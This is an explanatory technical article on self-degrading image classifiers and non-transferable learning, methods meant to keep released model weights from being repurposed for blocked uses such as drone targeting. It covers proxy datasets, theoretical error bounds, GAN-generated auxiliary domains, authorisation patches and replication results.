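# Blocking misuse of AI models without examples of the misuse data

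## Source, blocked and permitted data: the problem defined

A trained AI model can usually do more than its developer intended. A network trained to recognise vehicles in traffic photographs also learns about outlines, wheels and shadows, which other people can use for purposes the developer would never allow. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for such uses and stop them, but it loses that control if it releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can then download, change and share them. Several research groups have therefore tried to build the restriction into the weights by training self-degrading models, which work well on their intended data but perform worse when someone applies them to a blocked kind of data or retrains them for a blocked task.

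The developer rarely has the data a future misuser will use. Training requires examples, so the developer trains the model to fail on a substitute. This can be images generated from a text description, distorted copies of the model's own training data, or a public dataset of a similar kind. The result depends on whether the model also fails on the misuser's data, and on how much harmless data it fails on as well.

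Suppose a developer releases an image classifier that sorts pictures of vehicles into ten types. Its training pictures were ground-level photographs of traffic and building sites, and the developer does not want it inside a weapons-targeting system. The worry is a standard one in this literature. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, give the case of someone who adapts an open object-recognition model so that shop-bought drones become loitering munitions, weapons that circle until they find a target. Five bodies of data matter in the example:

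| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain | Data on which the model must keep working well | Photographs of traffic and building sites |
| Blocked domain | Data or task on which the model should fail | Pictures of military vehicles, for choosing targets |
| Permitted domain | Data outside both, on which anyone may use the model | Aerial pictures of tractors and excavators, for land surveys |
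| Proxy dataset | What the defender trains on in place of the attacker's data | A public collection of tank photographs, or generated images |
| Attacker's data | What a misuser actually applies the model to, or retrains it on | Footage from the misuser's own drones |

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a rule that gives the right label for each input. Papers on self-degrading models also call the blocked domain the "target", "restricted" or "prohibited" domain.

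### Direct use and fine-tuning

A misuser can apply the released classifier unchanged, but fine-tuning it is more powerful. In fine-tuning, the misuser starts from the released weights and continues training on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training needed. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) breaks the procedure into three choices: how much of the network to copy (all of it, or all but a freshly randomised last layer), which parameters to update (every one, or only the last layer), and how to run the optimisation (the update rule, the step size, the number of examples per step). Starting from trained weights gives a large head start. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that began from random weights reached 62.7% accuracy after 20 passes through the data, while one that had first learned from other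 photographs reached about 85%.

Non-transferable learning, or NTL, is the older line of work and considers direct use only. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, split the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier on top of it. They then minimise

L = L(source) − min(β, α · L(auxiliary) · distance)

L(source) is the ordinary training loss on the source domain, which falls as the model's answers there improve. L(auxiliary) is the same loss on an auxiliary domain, the data on which the model should fail. The minus sign makes the optimiser increase this loss. The constant α scales the auxiliary term, and the cap β keeps it from outweighing the source term.

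The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), again with a scale and a cap. It compares two sets of feature vectors through the similarities between pairs:

MMD = average k(s, s′) − 2 · average k(s, a) + average k(a, a′), where k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²)

Here s and s′ are features of source images, and a and a′ are features of auxiliary images. The similarity k is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The MMD is therefore 0 for two sets with the same distribution and nearly 2 for two tight clusters far apart. Raising the MMD during training moves traffic photographs and tank photographs into separate regions of the network's feature space.

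The method works when the model is used directly. Wang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits from one collection (MNIST) and tested it on digits from American envelopes (USPS). They report that NTL cut accuracy on the envelope digits from 86.4% to 14.5%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing, while accuracy on the source digits fell only from 98.9% to 97.9%.

Deng and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call non-fine-tunable learning. Fine-tuning the released model for the blocked task should take the misuser about as much effort as training a new model from scratch, or more. Requiring more effort than that is pointless, since the misuser can always train from scratch instead. Most experiments towards this goal have used small classification tasks, although Deng and colleagues also tried an image generator. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on protecting text-to-image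 systems, says that extending the work to those systems is difficult because of their complicated structure, multiple components and extensive pre-training.

### Two ways to define the blocked domain

A developer can block everything except the source domain. In this approach, called source-only NTL, the developer has only source data, synthesises an auxiliary domain from it, and trains the model to fail there, hoping that it will also fail on all other domains. Nobody has to foresee the misuse, but the permitted domain is blocked too. The model fails for the survey company with its aerial pictures of tractors as well as for the drone builder, and perhaps also for a builder whose camera produces unusual colours. That may suit a firm that sells a model for one purpose and wants to protect it as property, which was the original motive for NTL. It suits our developer badly, because people download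 open models largely to apply them to something new.

The alternative is to block a named theme or task using a proxy dataset and leave the rest alone. NTL with samples of the blocked domain is called target-specified NTL, and most non-fine-tunable methods work the same way. This requires someone to decide in advance which misuse matters and find data that resembles it. Henderson and colleagues, for instance, assume a known harmful use.

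Blocking a theme also differs from blocking a task. A theme is a kind of input, such as pictures of faces, and a task is a question about those inputs, such as the race of the person shown. Deng and colleagues built a training loss for each. The loss that uses labels suppresses only the labelled task, so a network that can no longer sort faces by race may still sort them by gender. The loss that uses images alone pushes the network to give every class equal probability, which suppresses all classification of such images. For weapons targeting, either approach could block too much or too little. A theme-wide block on military vehicles would also stop a museum from using the model to catalogue its tanks, while a block on one set of labels might not prevent a slightly different targeting task.

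### What the defender has in hand

A defender who knows more about the blocked domain can target the restriction more precisely. With labelled samples, the defender can train the model directly against the correct answers. With unlabelled samples, the defender can still scramble the features of such images or flatten the network's outputs for them. A defender with only a text description ("armoured vehicles seen from the air") must first turn it into images, and one with no information about the blocked domain has to work outwards from the source data. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) bases its threat model on the first three of these levels.

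Research has concentrated on the easiest case, in which the defender has labelled samples of the blocked domain. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey by Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), tabulates eleven methods, and eight of them use such samples. The samples make training easier, but they are the defender's own and only a proxy for the misuser's data. For example, a few thousand labelled photographs of tanks in museums represent the blocked domain only if drone footage of tanks under trees belongs to the same domain, which is uncertain.

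### Whose data goes into the test

The developer of a self-degrading model wants high accuracy on the source and permitted domains and low accuracy on the blocked domain. The benchmark of Hong and colleagues measures only source and blocked accuracy, and its score is the average of source accuracy and 100% minus blocked accuracy. A vehicle classifier with 85% accuracy on traffic photographs and 10% on tanks would score 87.5%, regardless of its accuracy on permitted data such as aerial pictures of tractors. The score therefore cannot measure false triggering, which is the loss of performance on permitted data because the model treats it like blocked data.

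The source of the test images also matters for the blocked domain. In a same-distribution test, the attacker's data is a fresh sample from the defender's own dataset. Deng and colleagues, for example, split the training set of each restricted dataset into two equal parts, one for the defender and one for the simulated attacker. The two halves share cameras, file formats and labelling habits, and differ only by chance. In a held-out test, the attacker's data comes from a dataset or category that the defender never used. For the vehicle classifier, the defender could train against museum photographs and then test on drone footage from another collection. A same-distribution test can show that the method works on unseen images, but not that it works on an unseen dataset, which is what a real misuser brings.

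### What a proxy can guarantee

For direct use, a result from research on domain adaptation relates failure on the proxy to failure on the attacker's data. That research has the opposite aim, which is to make a classifier trained in one domain work in another. Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on the classifier's error in the new domain. Exchanging the two domains and rearranging the inequality gives a lower limit on the error that the attacker will meet.

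Let P be the proxy data and A the attacker's data. Let H be a set of classifiers, such as all those that one network architecture can represent, and let h, a member of H, be the released model. Let err(h; P) be the share of P that h gets wrong, and let dis(h, g; P) be the share of P on which classifiers h and g disagree. Ben-David and colleagues worked with two classes. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the disagreement rate for any number of classes, so the argument applies unchanged to our ten vehicle types.

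Two further quantities enter. The divergence d(P, A) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between their disagreement rate on P and their disagreement rate on A. (Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor of two, so in their notation there is nothing to halve.) The joint error λ belongs to g, the single classifier in H that does best on both domains together: λ = err(g; P) + err(g; A). Then:

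1. err(h; P) ≤ dis(h, g; P) + err(g; P). Wherever h is wrong, either h differs from g or g is wrong too.
2. dis(h, g; P) ≤ dis(h, g; A) + ½ d(P, A). This follows from the definition of the divergence.
3. dis(h, g; A) ≤ err(h; A) + err(g; A). Wherever h and g differ, at least one of them is wrong.

Putting the three together and moving terms across gives

err(h; A) ≥ err(h; P) − ½ d(P, A) − λ

Suppose the released classifier gets 90% of the proxy images wrong, which is chance level with ten types. Let half the divergence be 0.15 and the joint error 0.05. The error on the attacker's data is then at least 0.90 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.70, so the attacker can expect at most 30% accuracy.

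A figure of 0.15 means the two datasets must be nearly impossible to tell apart. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a divergence of this family by training a classifier to distinguish the two domains. If the best such classifier is right with probability p on an even mixture, half the divergence is 2p − 1, so 0.15 corresponds to p = 57.5%.

Real datasets are seldom so similar. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) trained a network to identify which of three large web collections a photograph came from. The collections were broad sets of everyday pictures with no deliberate difference in subject, yet the network was right on 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. A three-way classifier as accurate as the first network can also tell the collections apart two at a time, with at least the same accuracy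 on average, so half the divergence for an average pair is at least 0.69. With the other numbers unchanged, the guaranteed error drops from 0.70 to at most 0.16.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute what the networks had learned to detect. They note that twenty expert volunteers in Liu and He's study scored only 45.4%, and they attribute much of the networks' success to image resolution, because resizing files of different original sizes leaves faint traces. When they instead grouped the pictures by content, using features from a general-purpose vision network, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. This is limited evidence that the collections are similar, because clustering finds the largest groupings, and a real difference between collections may not be among them. The resolution finding is a problem for the defender, because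 a self-degrading network could learn to fail on the resizing traces in the proxy files and learn nothing about tanks. It would then still work on tank footage without those traces.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) explains why the bound often guarantees nothing in practice. The divergence uses the worst pair of classifiers in H, and a rich class nearly always contains a pair that separates the two domains. Rosenfeld and Garg, like Zhang and colleagues, therefore fix one classifier, the one in use, and let only its rival vary. This tightens the bound, but a self-degrading model has an obvious rival, the ordinary network from before the treatment. If the two differ on 90% of the proxy images and on only 10% of the attacker's, the penalty is 0.80 and almost nothing remains of the guarantee. Rosenfeld and Garg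 also find some reassurance in the fact that people don't normally pick test data to defeat a particular classifier. But a misuser may well pick data to suit the model, trying crops, sensors and file formats until it works.

The defender cannot evaluate the bound before release, because estimating the divergence requires unlabelled samples of the attacker's data and estimating the joint error requires labelled ones. The bound is useful for showing what carry-over depends on.

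It also shows what happens to permitted data. Let M be the aerial pictures of tractors and excavators. The derivation never used the fact that A belonged to an attacker, so it holds for M as well:

err(h; M) ≥ err(h; P) − ½ d(P, M) − λ′

where λ′ is the joint error for P and M. If half the divergence between tanks and tractors is 0.20 and the joint error is again 0.05, the survey company faces an error of at least 0.65. Carry-over and false triggering thus have one cause, closeness to the proxy. A defender who broadens the proxy to catch more of the drone footage will tend to catch more tractors too. What the defender needs is a proxy that lies near the attacker's data and far from the permitted data, and if tanks seen from the air resemble tractors seen from the air more than they resemble tanks in a museum, no training method will supply one.

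Permitted data far from the proxy can still have high error, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with any error. The original upper bound, applied to the source domain S and the permitted data M, limits this error: err(h; M) ≤ err(h; S) + ½ d(S, M) + λ″, where λ″ is the joint error for S and M. The model therefore stays accurate on permitted data close to the source domain. Aerial tractors fall in between, since they are civilian like the source pictures and aerial like the drone footage, and the theory is little help in predicting the error on them.

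### Once the attacker fine-tunes

The bound compares the errors of one classifier on two bodies of data, and fine-tuning replaces that classifier. The bound still holds for the new classifier, but the 90% error on the proxy was the old classifier's. If fine-tuning on drone footage also lowers the proxy error to 0.15, the right-hand side becomes 0.15 − 0.15 − 0.05, which is negative, so the bound rules out nothing. The small joint error is now also a disadvantage for the defender, because it means that some classifier in H has at most 5% error on the attacker's data. The bound has no term for how hard it is to reach that classifier from the released weights.

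The blocked ability is easy to recover in a plain NTL network. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of an NTL network that had 10.3% accuracy on its blocked domain. After one pass through the data, its accuracy was 11.7%, against 42.8% for an unprotected network, so the protection did delay recovery. But accuracy rose to 72.5% after five passes and 84.4% after twenty, level with the unprotected network's 84.8%. Fine-tuning with a freshly randomised last layer brought it to 86.7%. Hong and colleagues gave their simulated attackers only a tenth of the training set and saw a smaller recovery on a different network, from 9.9% to 37.8% at best. But a method that adapts a network using only unlabelled images raised the same model's accuracy to 52.8%, and an attack that used only altered source images and no blocked data raised it to 44.3%.

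One reason, Ding and colleagues suggest, is that moving the blocked images far from the source images in feature space does not mix the blocked images together. Tanks and rocket launchers may end up far from delivery vans but also far from each other, in which case a new last layer can still separate them.

Non-fine-tunable methods simulate the attack during training. The defender repeatedly fine-tunes copies of the model on proxy data, measures how well each copy performs, and adjusts the released weights so that later copies perform worse. The bound could apply to each of these copies individually, but the attacker's copy is not one of them because it has learned from other data. For these methods, only a held-out test can show whether the attacker's copy also performs poorly.

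## Source-only NTL: generating unseen domains with an adversarial network

Wang and colleagues created an auxiliary domain from source data alone. They trained an image generator on the source domain, pushed its output away from the source in several ways, and used the resulting images in the NTL loss. They tested the finished models on image datasets that were not used in training.

### The loss and its caps

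With the scale and cap on the distance written out, the NTL loss is

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis), where L_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD)

Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label, for both the source loss L_S and the auxiliary loss L_A. In their experiments, they set the scaling factors α and α′ to 0.1 and the caps β and β′ to 1.0.

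Because L_A and L_dis are multiplied together, training has to raise both. If the network misclassifies the auxiliary images but gives them the same features as source images, L_dis is zero and so is the whole term. Wang and colleagues considered a simpler loss without L_dis but rejected it because training might then change only the classifier, the last part of the network, and leave a feature extractor that still works on the blocked data. Anyone with a few labelled examples could then retrain the classifier and restore the blocked ability.

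Without the outer cap β, L_A could grow without limit as the network became more confident in its wrong answers, and the total loss would keep falling regardless of source accuracy. With the cap, once α · L_A · L_dis reaches 1, the term is constant and further training improves only the source loss. When L_dis is at its own cap, this happens at L_A = 10.

The inner cap β′ matters less. With a single Gaussian similarity, the MMD stays below 2, so α′ · MMD stays below 0.2. But the experiments use five, each with a different width. If the code adds them, the MMD can approach 10, which brings α′ · MMD just up to the cap.

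The loss makes the features depend on the domain, which is the reverse of normal practice. A network that should generalise needs to produce the same features for a digit whether it came from an envelope or a street sign. But if the features are the same, the network must treat both sources alike, so it cannot read digits from one and fail on the other.

Wang and colleagues express this through mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Let x be the image, z its features, y its label and n its domain (source or auxiliary). They want I(z; n), the information that the features carry about the domain, to be high. With two equally common domains it lies between 0 and 1 bit. The argument has three steps:

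1. The network derives the features from the image alone, so they cannot reveal more about the label and domain than about the image: I(z; x) ≥ I(z; y, n).
2. The information about label and domain together splits into two parts: I(z; y, n) = I(z; n) + I(z; y | n).
3. Therefore I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n).

Raising L_A lowers I(z; y | n), the information the features carry about the label once the domain is known. This raises the upper limit on I(z; n) but doesn't necessarily raise I(z; n) itself, which the MMD term is meant to do. Wang and colleagues argue that I(z; n) grows with the MMD, provided the features of each domain are spread symmetrically around their centre. They also estimated I(z; n) during training on MNIST and saw it rise.

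### Distance and direction

The auxiliary images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. In this version, the generator also receives a label, such as "7", and the discriminator has a second output that predicts the digit. In each round, the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, while the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones and to label the real ones. Both then train together until the discriminator classifies the generated image as the requested digit. The auxiliary images need reliable labels because L_A compares the classifier's predictions with them.

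At this point the generator only imitates the source domain. To move its output away, Wang and colleagues freeze the discriminator and continue to train the generator on

L_aug = −min(d, MMD) + CE

The MMD compares the discriminator's features for source and generated images. The first term rewards distance only up to the limit d, so the generated images end up roughly that far from the source. The method uses five limits, from 0.1 to 0.5. CE is the cross-entropy, a classification loss that rises when the discriminator no longer recognises the requested digit. Without it, the generator could reach any distance by producing noise, and making a classifier fail on noise does not prevent misuse.

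The discriminator is trained only on source images and imitations of them. Any kind of change it has learned to ignore adds no distance, however obvious the change is to a person. Likewise, "recognisable" means recognisable to this network, not necessarily to a person.

Varying distance alone gives little variety, because the optimiser follows the steepest route and the five sets may differ only in the strength of one distortion. To vary the direction too, Wang and colleagues copy the trained GAN and freeze part of the generator in each copy. They divide each layer's filters into four equal parts and freeze one part in the first copy, two in the second and three in the third, so each copy has to reach the required distance by changing the unfrozen filters. Taken literally, this rule freezes the fourth copy completely, so the code presumably starts with an unfrozen copy. Five distances and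 four directions make twenty combinations. The auxiliary domain is always as large as the source set of 8,000 images, which leaves about 400 images per combination if the shares are equal.

Suppose the vehicle classifier's generator only learned to darken traffic photographs. Images at several distances from the source data would teach the classifier to fail at dusk and at night, but it might still work in snow or from the air. If the generator instead produced many kinds of distortion, all extreme, the classifier might still work with a slightly different camera. Each synthetic set gives a separate lower bound on the attacker's error, and the highest of these bounds applies. It is therefore enough for the attacker's data to be close to one of the twenty sets, and more varied sets make this more likely.

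Even so, four directions are very few for images with thousands of pixel values. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Say No to Freeloader* that the generator's directions are fixed in advance. The directions are also nested, since each copy can change only a subset of what the previous copy could change. The order of a network's filters has no particular connection to how cameras or handwriting differ. If the method works on unseen data, the classifier's failure must generalize well beyond the generated samples.

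### Five collections of digits

The main experiment uses five collections of images of the digits 0 to 9: MNIST (handwriting), USPS (envelopes), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View), MNIST-M (MNIST digits over varied backgrounds) and SYN-D (synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds). Wang and colleagues trained each network on 8,000 images, tested it on 1,000 from each collection, and averaged three runs. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy of an ordinary network, target-specified NTL and source-only NTL, in that order. The last column gives the average relative drop for the two NTL versions.

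| Source | On MNIST | On USPS | On SVHN | On MNIST-M | On SYN-D | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | 86.4 / 14.5 / 13.8 | 33.3 / 13.1 / 20.8 | 57.4 / 9.8 / 13.4 | 35.7 / 8.9 / 11.0 | 78.2 / 72.3 |
| USPS | 84.7 / 8.6 / 6.7 | – | 26.8 / 8.6 / 6.0 | 31.5 / 9.8 / 10.1 | 37.5 / 8.8 / 8.6 | 80.2 / 82.6 |
| SVHN | 52.0 / 9.5 / 12.3 | 69.0 / 14.2 / 8.9 | – | 34.7 / 10.2 / 11.3 | 55.1 / 11.6 / 12.7 | 78.4 / 78.6 |
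| MNIST-M | 97.0 / 11.7 / 14.7 | 80.0 / 13.7 / 7.8 | 47.8 / 19.1 / 7.8 | – | 45.5 / 10.2 / 20.1 | 79.8 / 81.4 |
| SYN-D | 60.4 / 10.7 / 39.2 | 74.6 / 6.8 / 9.5 | 37.8 / 8.3 / 11.4 | 35.0 / 12.5 / 20.7 | – | 81.6 / 61.1 |

Source-only NTL blocked unseen domains surprisingly well. With MNIST as the source, it reduced accuracy on USPS to 13.8%, slightly lower than target-specified NTL did, although the network had never seen a USPS digit. Accuracy on the target was under 15% in sixteen of the twenty source-target pairs. Accuracy on the source domain fell by between 0 and 2.4% of its ordinary value.

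The comparison also puts the source-only version at a disadvantage. For target-specified NTL, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each pair of collections and tested it on data from the same collection it had trained against. For source-only NTL, they trained one model per source, and that model has to fail on all four collections it had not seen in training.

With USPS as the source, source-only NTL even has a larger average drop, 82.6% against 80.2%, but the difference has no practical meaning. Both versions block completely, because the remaining accuracy is about 8% in one case and 9% in the other, below the 10% from random guessing. The advantages for SVHN and MNIST-M are equally slight, at about one percentage point of accuracy or less.

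SYN-D is the exception. With it as the source, the average drop is 61% when the method has to generate its auxiliary data and 82% when it is given real data. MNIST digits cause most of the gap, as the network still classifies 39.2% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but the handwriting may be the reason. The two datasets in that row that the method doesn't fully block, MNIST and MNIST-M, contain the same handwriting, and perhaps none of the four directions led from the synthetic digits towards it. Plain backgrounds alone cannot explain the result, because USPS digits have them too and the network classifies only 9.5% of those correctly.

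The 20.8% accuracy on SVHN, with MNIST as the source, may not be a real leak. Ones are common in house numbers, so a network that answered "one" to every picture would score well above 10%. In a separate test of target-specified NTL from MNIST to USPS, accuracy stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% when Wang and colleagues varied α and α′ fiftyfold, which hints that the network gave nearly every USPS digit the same answer. A fixed answer cannot explain the 39.2% on MNIST, though, because its digits are about equally frequent.

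*Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the released code and published settings, and got different results. Accuracy from SYN-D to MNIST was 14.4% instead of 39.2%, but accuracy rose from 14.7% to 22.9% for MNIST-M to MNIST and from 12.7% to 18.6% for SVHN to SYN-D. The original three runs had agreed on the 39.2% to within about one point, so the SYN-D to MNIST leak was consistent in the original experiment but did not appear in the repeat. GAN training is sensitive to small differences in set-up, and these may determine which unseen datasets the synthetic images cover.

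*Say No to Freeloader* shows the same pattern in its own tests on four of the collections, without SYN-D. On average, source-only NTL lost 75.1% of the ordinary accuracy and target-specified NTL lost 76.3%. With SVHN as the source, the figures were 64.1% and 77.3%, while with MNIST the source-only version did better by more than eight points. The averages held up when the tests were repeated, but the results for individual pairs of source and target data did not. This is a problem for a defender, who needs to know whether the method blocks a particular attacker's data and cannot find out without testing on it.

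### Photographs

Wang and colleagues report equally good results on photographs. STL10 has the same ten classes of animals and vehicles as CIFAR10. A source-only model for CIFAR10 had 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 10.2% on STL10. A model for STL10 had 84.9% accuracy on STL10 and 10.2% on CIFAR10. VisDA has twelve classes of objects and is divided into synthetic and real images. A model for the synthetic images scored 95.7% on them and 14.6% on the real images, where guessing gives 8.3%. On a second network architecture, accuracy on the real images fell from 45.2% to 11.3%, compared with 8.9% for the version that had trained on real images.

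The repeat by Hong, Wang and colleagues disagrees sharply:

| Source → test data (image width) | Ordinary network | Target-specified NTL | Source-only NTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 → STL10 (32 pixels) | 61.6% | 49.6% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR10 → STL10 (64 pixels) | 67.6% | 9.9% | 47.2% |
| VisDA synthetic → real (64 pixels) | 35.6% | 8.5% | 18.4% |
| Office-Home products → clip art (64 pixels) | 31.6% | 22.3% | 27.0% |

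In the second row, which is the most informative, the loss reduced accuracy to chance with real STL10 pictures, but the model kept about two thirds of its ordinary accuracy with generated ones. The generator is therefore probably the cause. Hong, Wang and colleagues were presenting a competing method and had little incentive to get the best out of this one, but the same code did work when they used real data. It is unclear why the original figure was so much lower.

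The last row shows another weakness, which better synthetic images would not fix. Even samples of the blocked domain helped little on Office-Home, which has 65 categories. In their survey, Hong and colleagues found the same for target-specified NTL over several pairs of Office-Home domains, where blocked accuracy fell only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, which has 345 categories, blocked accuracy did fall, but source accuracy also fell, from 45.6% to 7.6%.

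The settings also matter more for photographs. Wang and colleagues conclude that NTL works with different scaling factors. This holds for MNIST, where average accuracy outside the source stayed between 9.4% and 15.3% as α′ varied from 0.01 to 0.5. For VisDA, it was 14.6% at the published value of 0.1 but between 19.4% and 32.5% at the other four values. Source accuracy was above 94% throughout, so a developer with only source data could not tell which of the five models retained more accuracy on other domains.

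### The authorised patch

A stricter variant restricts the model to source images that carry an agreed mark. Wang and colleagues use a faint grid, which they call a patch. They add a fixed amount (20 out of 255 for MNIST, 80 for CIFAR10 and 100 for VisDA) to the red value of every pixel whose row or column number is even. This changes three quarters of the pixels but leaves the content easy to recognise, and an ordinary MNIST network scores 99.5% with or without the patch.

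The patched source images now form the source domain. The auxiliary domain consists of the source images without the patch and generated images both with and without it. The network should therefore be accurate only on source images that have the patch. This worked for MNIST, where accuracy was 98.5% on patched digits, 11.6% on unpatched digits, and at most 17.7% on any other image collection.

The worst leak among the digits was in the model for patched MNIST-M, which correctly classified 42.7% of patched MNIST digits. It classified only 9.5% of MNIST digits correctly without the patch, so the patch caused the leak. Training had included patched synthetic images to prevent this, but the protection did not extend to patched real images. Plain source-only NTL had left 14.7% accuracy for this pair of datasets, so adding the patch made this case worse. The same thing happened with photographs,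 where a model for patched CIFAR10 correctly classified 42.3% of patched STL10 images and 13.5% of unpatched ones. The leak in the model for SYN-D was instead on its own source digits, 33.7% of which it still classified correctly when they lacked the patch.

Wang and colleagues consider 42.7% accuracy low enough to discourage unauthorised users. It may discourage a firm that wants a product to sell, since an ordinary network reaches 97.0% on the same digits, but it is less reassuring against someone who can try the patch on many kinds of data. Wang and colleagues leave forgery to later work, and forging this patch takes one line of code. The patch is in effect a password, which suits a company with a few known customers. A developer who releases weights to the public would have to publish the patch too, and misusers could then add it to their own images.

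The patch also does not seem to make the model fail more reliably outside the authorised domain. In *Say No to Freeloader*'s comparison on digits and photographs, NTL's average accuracy there was 18.0% when the model required the patch and 16.9% when it did not. These averages deserve some caution because NTL's accuracy on authorised data is about 99% in the same comparison, while an ordinary network reaches only 91.2% on SVHN elsewhere in the paper.

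### What "all other domains" covers

Wang and colleagues say source-only NTL aims to worsen performance in all domains other than the source. But in all their tests, the other domain has the same labels as the source: the ten digits, the ten classes of CIFAR10 or the twelve of VisDA. All nine datasets in the benchmark from Hong and colleagues' survey have the same restriction. This is partly unavoidable, because a network with ten outputs for digits has no output for letters, and nobody can measure its accuracy on letters without first replacing its last layer.

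The generator has the same restriction. The cross-entropy term forces every synthetic image to show one of the source classes, so the auxiliary domain contains only those classes in altered styles. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the model often fails on its own classes when they appear in another style. For the vehicle classifier, that would cover the same ten types of vehicle in fog or through another camera. It might also cover them as seen from a drone, if a generator that started from street-level pictures could produce anything like an aerial view. It would not cover a misuser who fine-tunes the model by fitting a new last layer to sort tanks by model. Deng and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning removes NTL's protection even for the labels it was meant to block.

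Even under that narrower claim, it is surprising that twenty crude distortions of one collection can stop a network from recognizing images in four others. *Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile* (2024) offers a possible explanation. It reports that NTL networks lose accuracy widely on third-party domains, which are neither the source nor the auxiliary domain used in training. The networks tend to treat this data like the blocked domain even when it differs only slightly from the source. Source-only NTL may therefore work on unseen domains more because the network rejects almost anything unfamiliar than because the synthetic images resemble the attacker's data.

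This is a problem for permitted data, because the survey company's aerial tractors are unfamiliar too. *Say No to Freeloader* acknowledges that some loss of generality follows naturally when the blocked domain is unknown, and leaves the trade-off to future research. High source accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test images come from the same collection as the training images.

A small experiment by Hong, Wang and colleagues shows an extreme case of this failure. They coloured MNIST zeros red and ones green, and trained target-specified NTL to classify these correctly and fail on ordinary USPS digits. The network scored 100% on the coloured digits and 50.8% on USPS, which is chance level for two classes. When they turned the MNIST digits white without changing their shapes, accuracy fell to 49.2%, because the network had learned the colours. Colour predicted the label perfectly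 in training, so an ordinary network might have made the same mistake, but they did not test one. Their own method, trained on the same images, still classified 97.2% of the white digits correctly.

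## DSO, CUTI-domain, H-NTL and MAP: other substitutes for unseen domains

The GAN in the original source-only method produces only a few kinds of distortion, and the developer can't tell in advance which unseen domains they will cover. Four later methods use other substitutes for those domains. Domain Specified Optimization (DSO) puts wrong labels on selected source images, CUTI-domain adds images with random styles, H-NTL uses ordinary photo edits, and MAP recovers images from an already trained network. All four are meant to stop direct use and don't address fine-tuning on the blocked domain.

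### Wrong labels on selected source images

Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization*, argue that a developer need only worry about domains close to the source, because an ordinary network already does badly on distant ones. They consider every distribution within a set distance of the source and train against the worst of them. With S for the source distribution, f for the network and ℓ for the classification loss, training minimises

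L = E_S[ℓ(f(x), y)] + K · max over P in B(S, ρ) of E_P[ℓ(f(x), y + 1)]

The first term is ordinary training. In the second, y + 1 is the next class (the last wraps round to the first), so a picture of a van might get the label "excavator". The second term is low only if the network gives these wrong answers even on the distribution P where they are hardest to teach. Because the network learns a definite wrong answer, this term cannot fall below zero, so the loss needs no cap like the one in the NTL loss. The survey by Hong and colleagues finds that objectives of this kind converge better than those that push the network away from the right answer.

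B(S, ρ) is the set of allowed distributions, with radius ρ. Let w(x) be how many times more common an image is under P than under S. The distance between the two distributions is the average of ½(w(x) − 1)². In practice, the method limits this distance within each training batch to ρ divided by the number of images. With the published settings (ρ = 50 and 32 images), the distance can reach about 1.56, which allows all the weight to fall on roughly eight of the 32 images. At ρ = 300, the largest value in the sensitivity test, all the weight could fall on one or two images. The radius therefore controls how small and unusual a part of the source data may stand in for an unseen domain. Wang, Chi and colleagues report that results hardly change for ρ between 50 and 300.

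Reweighting cannot create new images. If a few of the traffic photographs were taken at dusk, the set of distributions includes one made up mostly of dusk photographs, but none with aerial views unless the source has them. Wang, Chi and colleagues mention that another measure, the Wasserstein distance, would allow new images, but they reject it as too hard to compute. They also prove a guarantee for distributions outside the radius, but it assumes that these too consist of images the source could have produced. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover drone footage, where any failure depends on how the network generalises.

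The two terms of the loss train the network towards different labels for the same images, so it matters a great deal which images get the weight. The paper's formula gives it to images with a high loss under the wrong label, which are mostly those the network classifies correctly and confidently. The algorithm in the separate *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* (2023) gives it to hard images, those with a high loss under the right label. This makes more sense, because typical images keep their correct labels and odd ones stand in for other domains. The factor K also differs between the two documents. In the paper, K equals the distance between P and S up to 0.2 and is 1 beyond that, so the wrong-label term fades as P approaches the source. The appendix reverses the two cases. It is unclear which version produced the results.

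The appendix gives accuracies for all twenty pairs of the five collections of digit images. On the unseen collection, an ordinary network averaged 64%, GAN-based NTL 47% and DSO 40%. DSO lowered source accuracy by one to four percentage points. The 47% is surprising because the original NTL results for the same pairs average 13%, and Wang, Chi and colleagues used the original code. They trained on the full collections instead of 8,000 images, which may explain part of the difference.

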